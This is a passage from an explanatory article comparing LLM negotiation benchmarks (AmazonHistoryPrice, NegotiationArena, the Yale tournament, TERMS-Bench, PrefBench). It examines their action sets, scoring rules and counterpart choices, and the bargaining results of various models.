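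The researchers trained Qwen3-30B as a seller on this payoff and compared it with 12 models without this training, including the original Qwen3-30B. Each model played 256 sessions over products that were not in the training set. The table gives four of the results.

| Seller | Average payoff | Deal rate | Average payoff in deals | Buyers contacted | Deals made with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
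| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.58 | 83% | 0.70 | 2.5 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.12 | 68% | 0.18 | 2.9 | 38% |
| Kimi K2.6, thinking | 0.08 | 64% | 0.13 | 2.2 | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | −0.15 | 36% | 0.05 | 2.4 | 57% |

GPT-5.1 wrote to almost every buyer but still sold to the richest in only 38% of its deals. Most of the untrained models avoided the poorest buyer, but they often sold to the middle one without checking whether another would pay more.

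Training changed the seller's behaviour in three stages. In the first 12 of 72 updates, it learned to stop selling below cost, which it had done in about a quarter of sessions. By update 30, its deal rate had risen from 46% to 62%, but it was contacting fewer buyers and selling at prices close to cost. After update 30, it started to find the richest buyer and hold out for a high price.

Two sessions over the same stroller organiser, which had a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75, show the difference. In one, the untrained model wrote only to the first buyer and accepted $19.00, a profit of 25 cents. In the other, the trained model asked all three buyers for the full list price. Two barely changed their offers. The third went from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the model accepted with its fifth message.

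Some of this skill may come from knowing how the test is set up. In every training session, exactly one buyer could afford the full list price. The prompt doesn't mention this, but a model can learn it over thousands of sessions and then find that buyer very effectively by insisting on the list price. The untrained models had no chance to learn this.

In a second test, the seller had nine messages for five buyers, who chose their own opening bids and whose budgets could be anywhere from 40% to 115% of the list price. With this budget range, about 67% of sessions have at least one buyer who can pay the list price. The trained seller's deal rate fell to 71%, while GPT-5.1's rose to 95%. The trained seller still had the higher average payoff, 0.54 against 0.40, because it earned much more per deal.

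However, the trained model's advantage in finding the richest buyer almost disappeared. The buyer with the largest budget made the highest opening bid in 64% of these sessions, so a seller could do well by simply choosing the highest opening bidder. GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off contacted only 1.1 buyers on average and sold to the richest in 69% of its deals, compared with 71% for the trained model. The buyers in this second test also came from the same training run as those the trained model had practised against, so it is unclear how well its strategy would work on other kinds of buyers.

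## What does a fixed action set make visible, and what does it rule out?

A fixed action set limits the kinds of moves a buyer or seller can make. Researchers use one mainly because prices in free text are ambiguous. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) quotes a GPT-4 buyer that asked, "Could you consider going a bit lower, maybe 45 ZUP?" (ZUP is the test's invented currency). The 45 could be a firm offer or a guess at what the seller might take, so if the seller had answered "all right," readers could disagree about whether it had sold the object.

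Bergemann and colleagues built the Yale test to solve this measurement problem. Without formal moves, researchers would have to rely on people to annotate every transcript or on another language model to interpret it.

### When the words and the action disagree

In the failed monitor sale from AmazonHistoryPrice, the ChatGPT seller three times named a price in its message but chose REJECT as its action. When the Llama-2-70b buyer opened at $350, the seller wrote that it could offer the monitor for $400, and it answered the next two bids by naming $395. The buyer stopped at $385, and the seller quit.

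In its messages, the seller made three offers and came down by $5, leaving the two sides $10 apart. But it never submitted an offer as an action, while the buyer submitted four bids, so the buyer had no offer it could accept, even at $395.

This affects more than the deal rate. Bergemann and colleagues measure a seller's concession rate as the part of its remaining margin that it gives up from one offer to the next:

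(old price − new price) / (old price − cost)

With the monitor's cost at $237.99, this formula gives a concession rate of 5/162.01, or about 3%, for the seller's words. It gives no rate for the seller's actions, because the seller never made an offer.

Xia and colleagues define an action as representing a party's "true intention." That is doubtful here, because a seller that writes "I can offer it to you for $395" probably does mean to offer it. They also say buying is hard partly because the seller prefers REJECT, but some of these rejections may have been offers with the wrong action attached. An action shows what a party committed to, which isn't always what it meant, so a deal rate depends partly on how well a model matches its actions to its words.

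The buyer's actions show a different fault. All four of its bids were over its budget, by $26 to $61. Both sides scored zero because there was no deal, as they would in any session without a deal where the buyer stayed within its budget. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues count an offer beyond a party's own limit as a critical violation even if the counterpart never accepts it.

### Tagged messages and trades in NegotiationArena

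NegotiationArena, a test by Bianchi and colleagues, has the model divide its reply into labelled fields for its name, resources, goal, reasoning, answer to the last proposal, message and new proposed trade. The software removes the private fields, including the reasoning, before it passes the reply to the other player. ACCEPT in the answer field ends the game. Players restate their name, resources and goal in every reply, which is meant to keep them from losing track of their situation.

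In the price game, a seller has one object that cost 40 ZUPs to make, and a buyer with 100 ZUPs values the object at 60. The seller makes the first offer, and the two players have up to ten rounds. Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 negotiations for each ordered pair of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-2 and Claude-2.1.

These models are now only of historical interest, but the result is still a useful contrast. Most pairs settled below 50 on average, so the buyer usually got more than half of the surplus. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying about 41 on average and getting 95% of the surplus. In AmazonHistoryPrice, a slightly later version of GPT-4 lost money as a buyer. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that buyers may have more room for tactics, but this doesn't explain why the two tests disagree. The tests differ in several ways, including who opens and how the researchers set the limits.

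One cause of the low prices was a misunderstanding. In 20% of its price games, GPT-3.5 apparently misread its goal as selling the object for exactly 40, its cost, rather than for as much as possible. A mistake like this is easy to find because each player has to restate its goal, but it would have looked like weak bargaining in a test that recorded only prices.

A message doesn't bind either player, but it can still change the price. Bianchi and colleagues told some players to act desperate, which raised their payoffs by 20% against a standard GPT-4.

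### Five action sets compared

| Test | Moves | To refuse and keep talking | To leave without a deal | Words the counterpart receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmazonHistoryPrice | BUY or SELL, REJECT, DEAL, QUIT | REJECT, or name a new price | QUIT | Talk |
| NegotiationArena, price game | Propose a trade, accept, reject | Propose another trade | The listed endings are acceptance and the turn limit | Message |
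| Yale test | Make an offer, respond to an offer, send a message, look up prices, quit, wait | Respond with a rejection | Quit | Messages |
| TERMS-Bench | Offer, Accept, Reject | Offer a new price or repeat the old one | Reject | A message with every move |
| PrefBench | Offer, accept, walk away | Offer again | Walk away | None |

The same action name can have opposite effects in different tests. Suppose the seller asks $95 for the desk and the buyer chooses "reject." In AmazonHistoryPrice and the Yale test, the talks continue and the seller can come down to $85. In TERMS-Bench, the session ends and both sides get nothing, so rejection counts can't be compared across tests.

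A model could also misread Reject as turning down a single offer. The buyer prompt in TERMS-Bench says to reject when further bargaining is unlikely to lead to an acceptable deal, but it never states outright that Reject ends the session. Strong models seem to have used the action correctly, since they closed nearly every feasible deal. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in the test, closed only 52%. Some of its failures might have occurred because it meant to refuse one offer and accidentally ended the talks, though Zhang and colleagues do not test this.

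When there is no bargaining zone, meaning no price both sides would accept, a separate exit move shows whether the model walked away. TERMS-Bench records whether a session ended because the model accepted, the counterpart accepted, the model left, the counterpart left or the rounds ran out. The 13 models it tested made only one deal in 7,800 such sessions, so deal counts barely distinguish them. But the share of these sessions that the model itself ended ranged from 6% for one model to 100% for another. The model at 6% nearly always kept bargaining until the counterpart left or the rounds ran out.

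### Malformed, unavailable and unprofitable moves

A move can go wrong in three ways. The software may be unable to read it, the rules may not allow it at that moment, or it may be legal but lose money. Tests handle each error differently, which affects the scores.

If a buyer sends a reply that the software can't read, AmazonHistoryPrice leaves the session out of the scores, while NegotiationArena interrupts the game. PrefBench tests only sellers. A seller's unreadable reply ends the session with no profit and counts toward a separate rate of invalid output.

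TERMS-Bench instead makes a move for the model. The software accepts the standing offer if it is no worse than the model's limit, and otherwise offers that limit. The desk's buyer would therefore pay $95. If the seller had been asking $110, the software would have bid the buyer's full $100, and the buyer could not then have gone lower without breaking another of the test's rules. Depending on the test, a formatting mistake can disappear from the results, score zero or lead to a bad bargain.

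The most common example of an unavailable move is accepting when there is no offer. TERMS-Bench counts this as a critical violation. In PrefBench, Lei records it as an unsuccessful step but leaves it out of the invalid-output rate, because the model followed the format. The PrefBench prompt warns the seller that it can accept only after the buyer has made a counteroffer.

Software doesn't always catch a move that the rules forbid. The buyer's list of actions in AmazonHistoryPrice doesn't include SELL, yet Baichuan2-13B, playing the buyer, opened the Apple Watch session with SELL $9. The software passed the move on to ChatGPT, and the session ended in the accidental bargain and was counted as valid.

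An impossible move can also change what the other side does. In one of NegotiationArena's games, GPT-4 had $100 to divide and offered GPT-3.5 half. GPT-3.5 had no money, but it proposed that each of them give $50. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake, then raised its offer to $60. Bianchi and colleagues call this "babysitting", where the weaker model's errors distract the stronger one and make it do worse.

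The last kind of mistake is the most important for bargaining tests to measure. In PrefBench, a seller may offer any price from zero up, including one below its cost. Lei allows this so that bad pricing shows up in the profit, and the prompt only advises against pricing below cost. TERMS-Bench also lets a model make a losing deal, but the loss lowers its score and the test counts a critical violation. Seven of its 13 models had no critical violations in 1,800 sessions each. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, at 2.06%, or 37 sessions.

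That headline rate combines different faults. A seller commits one critical violation whether it accepts a price below its cost or attaches a price to an Accept, but only the first is bad bargaining. Zhang and colleagues define separate rates for prices outside the allowed range, breaches of a party's own limit and invalid moves, which are more useful for identifying what went wrong.

Researchers could have the software block deals made at a loss, as Liu and colleagues did for their seller. But the test then cannot show whether the blocked model would have kept to its limit on its own.

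### Offers that can only move one way

PrefBench and TERMS-Bench also differ in how a party may change its price. A PrefBench seller who asks $10,000 in one round can ask $20,000 in the next. In TERMS-Bench, sellers can't raise their price and buyers can't lower theirs.

The prompt describes this as a hard rule, but the software doesn't enforce it on the tested model. It checks each offer against the previous one afterwards and logs any breach as a minor fault, which doesn't count towards the headline rate of critical violations. The software does enforce the rule on the simulated counterpart, by moving any counteroffer that would break it back into the allowed range.

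Waiting is safer for the buyer in TERMS-Bench because the counterpart can't raise its price. If it asks $85 for the desk, its next price will be no higher. The counterpart might still leave, but only after a grace period and only if the buyer's current bid is below the counterpart's cost. A seller in a real market could raise the price or sell to someone else, so TERMS-Bench probably rewards patience more than a real market would.

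The rule also makes an early mistake more expensive. A buyer that opens at $80 and then learns that the seller is in a hurry can stay at $80 but can't lower its offer to $70.

### Strategies that the rules remove

A fixed action set can exclude several ordinary tactics, including going back on a concession. The table uses the desk as an example.

| Rule | Where it applies | What a party cannot do |
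|---|---|---|
| Offers move only toward the other side | TERMS-Bench | Withdraw a bid of $80 and return to $70 |
| An offer is only a price for a fixed item | AmazonHistoryPrice, TERMS-Bench, PrefBench | Offer the desk for $90 with a chair or $80 without |
| An offer has no field for conditions | All five | Make a binding offer of $85 that holds only if the seller delivers by Friday |
| Leaving ends the session | AmazonHistoryPrice, Yale test, TERMS-Bench, PrefBench | Walk out and come back when the seller calls with a lower price |
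| Only an offer keeps the talks open | TERMS-Bench, PrefBench | Refuse $95 without stating any price in return |
| The parties exchange no messages | PrefBench | Argue, bluff or threaten to leave |

Except in PrefBench, a party can still put most of these tactics into words. The buyer can write that it will pay $85 if the seller delivers by Friday, but the software records only an offer of $85. If the seller accepts, the sale goes through whether or not anyone delivers the desk.

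Threats to leave have a similar problem. A buyer can write that $80 is its final offer, but no move commits it to leaving if the seller refuses. The seller can ignore the threat, and if the buyer does leave, the session ends before the seller can give in. The threat works only if the seller believes it. In TERMS-Bench it can't work at all, because the formulas for the counterpart's acceptances and counteroffers use prices, timing and hidden traits, but not what the model writes.

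Two of the tests allow bundling. NegotiationArena's trades list what each player gives, so they can cover several goods at once. A larger action set like this gives a model more ways to make both good and bad deals. In NegotiationArena's resource game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other starts with the reverse, and both try to maximise their total. GPT-4 often offered 10 units of X for 3 of Y, giving diversification as its reason, although the trade would leave it with seven fewer units.

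The Yale test has a field for a side offer, such as free delivery, and its prompt encourages models to explore bonuses and bundles. However, the score depends only on the price, so a model that follows this advice can lower its own score. Suppose the desk's seller asks for $95 with delivery or $90 without. A real shopper might be happy to pay the extra $5, but in this test the buyer would lose $5 of its surplus, and the seller would gain $5 by promising something that costs it nothing.

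These exclusions matter most when researchers use a test to predict how a model would bargain in practice. A good result under a narrow action set shows that the model can choose and time its prices, but not whether it would notice that the seller cares more about a quick sale than about an extra $5.

### PrefBench: valid moves, poor prices

Lei designed PrefBench, released in May 2026, to separate bargaining skill from the ability to follow the format. The language model sells a package of options, such as paint, wheels and upholstery, for a Mercedes-Benz E350. The catalogue has 20 options in 11 categories, and each package contains one from every category. The model receives the package's list price and its cost, which is half the list price, along with the buyer's age band, income band, household, car ownership and main use for the car.

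The simulator doesn't show the seller the most the buyer will pay. It calculates this amount from the buyer's income and price sensitivity, how well the package suits the buyer's tastes, and how long the talks have lasted, then adds random noise. If the seller's price is at or below this amount, the buyer accepts immediately. Otherwise the buyer may refuse, make a counteroffer or leave, and is more likely to leave when the gap is larger.

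On each of its five turns, the seller returns a move, a price and a short reason that the buyer never sees. The seller's score is the sale price minus the cost, or zero if there is no deal.

Lei ran three language models and two simple programs on the same 7,500 sessions. The random program usually picks a price from a very wide range. The concession program opens at 2.2 times the list price and comes down in equal steps to 1.1 times in the fifth round. If the buyer counters, it answers with a price between its own target and the buyer's figure.

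| Seller | Deal rate | Average profit | Profit per deal | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession program | 72.7% | $14,774 | $20,328 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | $6,816 | 1.03 |
| Random program | 57.7% | $6,572 | $11,392 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | $4,514 | $4,514 | 1.00 |

The language models produced no invalid output in any of these sessions and closed almost every deal, but two of them earned less than the random program. The third, DeepSeek V4 Flash, earned $177 more than the random program on average, though its 95% confidence interval overlaps with the program's. All three models usually made one offer, which the buyer accepted. Kimi K2.6 did this in all 7,500 sessions.

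The buyer's behaviour explains part of this pattern. The buyer accepts any price it can afford, so a low first price ends the session at once, whether or not the model had decided against further bargaining.

Lei gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a longer prompt, which warned that a high deal rate was not enough and that low prices could reduce profit. Its deal rate rose to 99.9%, but its average profit fell to $4,143. All these runs had reasoning switched off. In a separate run of 100 sessions with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4 Pro earned an average of $5,232 and produced one invalid reply. One hundred sessions are too few to rule out a benefit from reasoning, particularly in other models.

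### Did the models bargain badly, or misjudge the market?

Lei concludes that the models aimed for agreement instead of profit. Another possible explanation, based on the catalogue, is that they expected buyers to pay about the list price.

The list prices of the options add up to $9,570 for the cheapest possible package and $18,860 for the most expensive. The concession program's average profit per deal was $20,328. Since every package costs the seller at least $4,785, the program's average sale price was over $25,000, far above even the highest list price. The simulated buyers were willing to pay much more than a real customer, who could order the same options elsewhere at list price.

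If all options in a category are equally likely, the average list price is about $13,700 and the average cost is about $6,850. A seller who sold at the list price in every session would earn an average of about $6,850 per session, almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash's $6,816 per deal. Qwen3.6 Plus's average price works out at about 94% of the list price and Kimi K2.6's at about 83%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prices make sense for a seller who assumes that nobody pays more than the list price.

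The prompt may also have lowered prices. It includes a sample offer of $5,200 to show the required format. This is below the list price of every package and below the cost of all but 10 of the 162 possible packages. Lei doesn't test whether a different sample price would change the results.

The random program is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Its offers range from about $3,800 to $60,000, so it asks for close to $32,000 on average. It loses many buyers but makes a large profit from those who can pay. The narrow gap between it and DeepSeek V4 Flash shows that, with these buyers, asking for far too much is about as profitable as asking for the list price.

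Even so, the models could have opened high to find out whether these buyers would pay more than expected, at the risk of losing some of them. They had five moves, and the prompt advised an ambitious opening offer when several rounds remained. They almost never tried this, so Lei's main point that perfect formatting and a 99% deal rate can hide weak pricing still holds. The size of the shortfall is a less useful measure of bargaining skill, because it depends on buyers who pay well above the list price.

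Those buyers come entirely from formulas written by Lei, the paper's only author. The age and income figures draw on public US statistics, but the hidden traits and the responses to offers are not based on observed negotiations. Lei acknowledges that estimating them would require real negotiation records. Lei also wrote the concession program, and chose its 2.2 and 1.1 multipliers in advance without tuning them on the simulator.

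PrefBench also replaces the transcript with a summary. Before each move, the model gets its own last offer, the buyer's last response, any counteroffer and the number of steps so far. The summary leaves out earlier prices, so in the fourth round it doesn't show whether the buyer has been raising its counteroffers quickly or barely at all. The models rarely reached a second round, so the summary can't explain their poor results. It would matter for a model that bargained longer, because the pattern of a buyer's counteroffers is one of the few clues to how much more that buyer would pay.

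## What can be learned when models bargain with each other?

The buyers in PrefBench follow formulas that Lei wrote. When a second language model plays the other side, every score depends on both models, so researchers need a way to tell whether a buyer bargained well or its seller bargained badly. They can give every model the same counterpart, or have every model bargain with all the others.

### The choice of counterpart

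If every buyer faces the same seller, as in AmazonHistoryPrice, differences in their scores come from the buyers. But a buyer can rank first by exploiting a weakness that other sellers don't have, and its score depends on how tough the chosen seller is.

In a round robin, every model plays both buyer and seller against every other model, and often against itself. Averaging over several counterparts reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. The average still depends on which models take part, and weak entrants raise everyone else's scores. A round robin also requires many pairings. Five models make 25, counting those of a model with itself, and a sixth model would add 11 more.

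In self-play, each model bargains only with a copy of itself, which makes it impossible to tell a good buyer from a weak seller. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, GPT-5.2 was the better buyer against both sellers. Against GPT-5-mini sellers, it took 52.3% of the surplus, compared with 41.9% for GPT-5-mini buyers. Against GPT-5.2 sellers, it took 37.9%, compared with 35.2% for GPT-5-mini buyers. Self-play alone would have ranked GPT-5-mini as the better buyer, at 41.9% to 37.9%, because it faced a weaker seller.

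Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) were early users of both self-play and matches between different models. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, they found that strong models sometimes lost to weaker ones. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a compromise between testing against a single counterpart and running a round robin, in which nine language models each face the same four programs so that no single program's weakness decides the result.

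### Two copies of Gemini trade one item

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, July 2024), an early self-play study from Google, had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a single item. The seller opened, and the two sides took turns. They could only make an offer, accept, reject or end the conversation. The researchers combined ten seller costs with ten buyer budgets, from $1,000 to $1,900, and ran ten sessions for each of the 100 combinations.

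The models closed about 92% of the feasible deals and made a deal in about 5% of the sessions where no price was acceptable to both sides. Deng and colleagues measure the split by subtracting one half from the seller's share of the surplus, so zero means an equal split and a positive number means the seller got more. The average was 8.7%, which gives the seller about 59% of the surplus.

They conclude that neither side could take much advantage of the other. They acknowledge that two equally weak bargainers could produce the same split, but argue that the models' written strategies show these two were capable. But some of those strategies were poor. In one session, a seller with a cost of $1,000 refused an offer of $1,050 and asked for $1,200, and the buyer, whose budget was $1,100, left.

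In a second experiment, the researchers told the buyer and seller each other's price limits and used the resulting prices to estimate how patient the models were. In Rubinstein's model, if both sides value a gain one turn later at δ times its value now, the side that opens gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus. When the researchers described both agents as busy and keen to close quickly, the seller got about 78% of the surplus, which implies δ = 0.28. When they told the agents to be patient, the seller got about 63%, which implies δ = 0.59.

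The direction matches the prediction of Rubinstein's model, but the exact values of δ mean little because the calculation assumes that impatience is the only reason the seller does better. If an ambitious first price also helps the seller, the δ values include that advantage as if it were impatience.

In a third version, the agents were again in a hurry, but only the buyer knew both limits. The split was about equal. Deng and colleagues say the buyer's information almost cancelled the seller's advantage from making the first offer. But the buyer had the same information in the version where the seller got 78%. Here the seller no longer knew the buyer's budget, so the experiment measures how much that knowledge was worth to the seller. In Erdogan and colleagues' tests, sellers who made the only offer also gained from knowing the buyer's budget.

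### The Yale tournament

Bergemann and colleagues tested five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 25 pairings. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 listings, 400 with a bargaining zone and 200 without, so each model's average in a role covers 2,000 sessions with a zone and 1,000 without. The table shows the results for the sessions with a zone.

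| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

In this tournament, o3 had both the largest surplus share and the highest deal rate in each role, although a tough bargainer might be expected to win more per deal but close fewer deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest surplus share and the lowest deal rate.

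The results for individual pairings show what the results would have been in a test with only one seller. Each cell shows the buyer's share of the surplus, and the seller gets the rest.

| Buyer | o3 selling | Gemini 2.5 Pro selling | GPT-4.1 selling | Gemini 2.5 Flash selling | DeepSeek-V3 selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32% | 33% | 56% | 53% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 37% | 50% | 51% | 58% |
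| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 27% | 40% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 23% | 39% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 17% | 27% | 30% | 37% |

Testing the buyers against any one of these sellers would have ranked them in nearly the same order as the full tournament. With only Gemini 2.5 Pro selling, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have overtaken o3 as the best buyer. With only Gemini 2.5 Flash selling, GPT-4.1 would have overtaken DeepSeek-V3. The other three sellers each give exactly the tournament's order.

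The scores themselves are much less stable. The o3 buyer got 32% of the surplus against an o3 seller and 62% against DeepSeek-V3. On average, buyers got 23% against the toughest seller and 50% against the softest, a gap of 27 percentage points. The best and worst buyers, averaged over all sellers, were 23 points apart. A buyer's score therefore depended at least as much on its seller as on its own bargaining. Self-play alone would have misleadingly ranked DeepSeek-V3 as the best buyer, at 49%.

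There is also little sign that particular pairs of models interacted in unusual ways. Among these five models, each model's average results as a buyer and as a seller explain most of what the round robin found. To predict the buyer's share in any pairing, we can add the buyer's average share to the average share the seller leaves to buyers, then subtract the overall average of 37%. For DeepSeek-V3 buying from o3, this gives 35 + 23 − 37 = 21%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. The predictions are within about four percentage points for all 25 pairings.

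### Measuring openings, concessions and patience

To explain these results, Bergemann and colleagues measured the models' behaviour in the feasible sessions. The paper's example session over a used laptop shows how the measures work. The seller's cost is $900 and the buyer's budget is $1,200. The seller asks for $1,400. The buyer says this is too high and offers $950. The seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer goes up to $1,050 and the seller accepts, so each side gains $150.

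- **Seller's opening:** the first price divided by the cost, 1,400/900 = 1.56.
- **Buyer's opening:** the fraction that the first bid cuts from the seller's price, (1,400 − 950)/1,400 = 0.32.
- **Seller's concession rate:** the seller gives up (1,400 − 1,150)/(1,400 − 900) = 0.50 of its remaining margin.
- **Buyer's concession rate:** the same for the buyer, (1,050 − 950)/(1,200 − 950) = 0.40.
- **Patience:** the number of rounds until the session ends. The example has five because it numbers each party's move as a round.

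| Model | Opening as seller | Concession rate as seller | Rounds as seller | Opening as buyer | Concession rate as buyer | Rounds as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 6.9 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 0.43 | 7.1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 6.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 0.54 | 6.0 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.7 |

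The o3 seller stands out for its first price, about three times its cost. It also had the highest concession rate of the sellers, but it started high enough to still ask for more than GPT-4.1 after conceding. With a cost of $75, the o3 seller would open at $228 (3.04 times the cost) and come down to $144 after giving up 55% of its margin. GPT-4.1's average opening would be $155, and its average concession would bring that down to $114, which is $30 less than o3's price.

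Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the most effective strategy is to open high, make measured concessions and be patient. The data fit this for o3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro must have done something different as a seller. It opened at almost the same multiple of its cost as GPT-4.1 but got 73% of the surplus, while GPT-4.1 got 58%. Gemini conceded more slowly and bargained for about one round longer.

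The evidence about Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer is weaker. Bergemann and colleagues describe it as cautious and accommodating, and attribute both its small surplus share and its low deal rate to this. But its opening bids were in the middle of the five models', more aggressive than GPT-4.1's or DeepSeek-V3's. Its fast concessions could explain why it got so little in its deals, but they can't easily explain the deals it missed, because the concession rate covers only sessions that ended in a valid deal. Excessive demands from sellers don't seem to be the main cause of the missed deals either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash closed deals more often with o3, the toughest seller (91.5%), than with DeepSeek-V3, the softest (83.3%).

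These are correlations across five models that differ in many other ways. For example, o3 reasons at length before it replies, which might improve its arithmetic, timing and messages as well as its opening price. Patience depends on both parties, since either can end a session, and a hard bargain may take longer. The tournament did not include a direct test of the opening price's effect, which would tell the same seller to open at twice its cost in some sessions and three times its cost in others.

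The bargaining advice in the prompt included an instruction to open aggressively. When o3 opened at three times its cost, it may have been following that instruction more fully than the other models, not choosing its own strategy. The ranking could be different without the advice.

### Do strong models adapt to each buyer?

Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's selling as price discrimination, or charging each buyer according to how much it is willing to pay. A seller can do this by starting with a high price and using the buyer's responses to judge when to stop conceding. They note that the o3 seller took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 68% from another o3. This difference shows that tougher buyers paid less, but it doesn't show that o3 had worked out their budgets.

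Their other evidence is that strong models did about equally well at all price levels. When the researchers sorted sessions into fifths by the buyer's budget, o3's surplus share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50%, while GPT-4.1's ranged from 26% to 39%. But a model can be consistent without being strong. DeepSeek-V3's share as a buyer varied by 6.4 percentage points, almost the same as o3's 6.1, though its average was 12 points lower. As a seller, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the five models, slightly ahead of o3.

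Sorting by budget also mostly separates cheap products from expensive ones. To show price discrimination, the researchers would need to vary one buyer model's budget for the same product and check whether the model paid more when its budget was higher.

### Why sellers got most of the surplus

Across all 25 pairings, sellers took an average of 63% of the surplus. Sellers may have gained from naming the first price, which is Bergemann and colleagues' explanation, but they could not check this because the buyer never opened the bargaining in their test. The rule for drawing costs and budgets may also have contributed.

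The turn limit could also have helped sellers if the seller's list price counts as the first move, as it does in the example session. The buyer would then move last, and since the seller couldn't respond to a counteroffer at that point, the seller would make the last offer that can be accepted. If the first round instead starts with the buyer's bid, after the list price, the buyer would make that last offer and have the advantage. Most sessions ended well before the limit, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

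Liang and Xu did vary who made the first offer, and the buyer's share of the surplus barely changed. Buyers got 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. However, both sides in their game knew the seller's cost. A high first price should have more influence on a buyer who has to guess the cost, so their result doesn't rule out the explanation for the Yale tournament.

### Selling at a loss to a stronger buyer

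Sellers sold below their cost in 55 of the 5,000 no-zone sessions (about 1%), and o3 was the buyer in 50 of those. The table shows how often each model sold at a loss.

| Seller | To o3, in 200 sessions | To the other four buyers, in 800 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 (11.5%) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 (9.5%) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 (3.5%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 (0.5%) | 5 (0.6%) |
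| o3 | 0 | 0 |

A limit violation is always a mistake by the model that accepts the price, but its frequency also depends on the counterpart. As a seller in no-zone sessions, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss only to o3, in more than one in nine of their sessions. Its average rate over all five buyers was 2.3%, which doesn't match its rate with any one of them.

Bergemann and colleagues read the higher violation rate among sellers as a sign that models find the seller's role harder when no deal is possible. The breakdown by buyer suggests a narrower explanation, that three of the sellers could not keep to their limits when the buyer was o3. As a seller, o3 had a similar but smaller effect on buyers, who exceeded their budgets only eight times in these sessions, six of them when buying from o3.

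It is unclear how o3 got these deals. The researchers suggest that its aggressive bargaining pressured weaker sellers. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro made slightly more aggressive opening bids than o3 in the feasible sessions, and no seller sold to it at a loss in 1,000 no-zone sessions. General weakness as a seller doesn't explain the losses either, since DeepSeek-V3 got the smallest surplus share of any seller but sold to o3 at a loss only once. Transcripts of these sessions might show whether o3's arguments, its persistence or a calculation error by the seller was responsible, but the paper doesn't include them.

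For someone using o3 to shop, these sales are bargains. They count as failures in the score because the seller loses more than the buyer gains. If the desk costs the seller $100 and o3, with a budget of $60, buys it for $50, o3 gains $10 and the seller loses $50. A company that uses a model to sell things should test it against the strongest buyers it is likely to meet, because a model with a near-zero violation rate against weak buyers may still make such sales to stronger ones.

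Newer models may be better at resisting bad deals, since those that Zhang and colleagues tested almost never made a deal in sessions where no price would suit both sides. But those models bargained against a program, and a buyer like o3 might have found weaknesses that the program did not.

### Matches between newer models

All five Yale models date from 2025, so their ranking is already history. The closest later round robin is in Liang and Xu's study, which matched GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with one another in both roles. These models negotiated a quantity and a payment, not just a price. All 1,440 sessions between different models ended in agreement. If we add the self-play results from the main study, the buyer's surplus shares are:

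| Buyer | GPT-5.2 selling | Gemini 3 Pro selling | Qwen3-Max selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model in matches between different companies' models, with an average of 67% as a buyer. Qwen3-Max averaged 60%, although it got the most from every seller in the table. The averages differ because they leave out self-play, which removes Qwen3-Max's sessions against itself, by far the softest seller. Those against Qwen3-Max make up half of Gemini 3 Pro's sessions as a buyer. Against GPT-5.2, the only seller included in both averages, Qwen3-Max got 59% and Gemini 3 Pro 54%.

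Liang and Xu also conclude that bargaining power depends on the pairing rather than the model. But a simpler description fits their figures, because the same sum of averages that worked for the Yale tournament predicts all nine shares to within three percentage points. Qwen3-Max is consistently a strong buyer and a weak seller, and its 91% in self-play reflects both.

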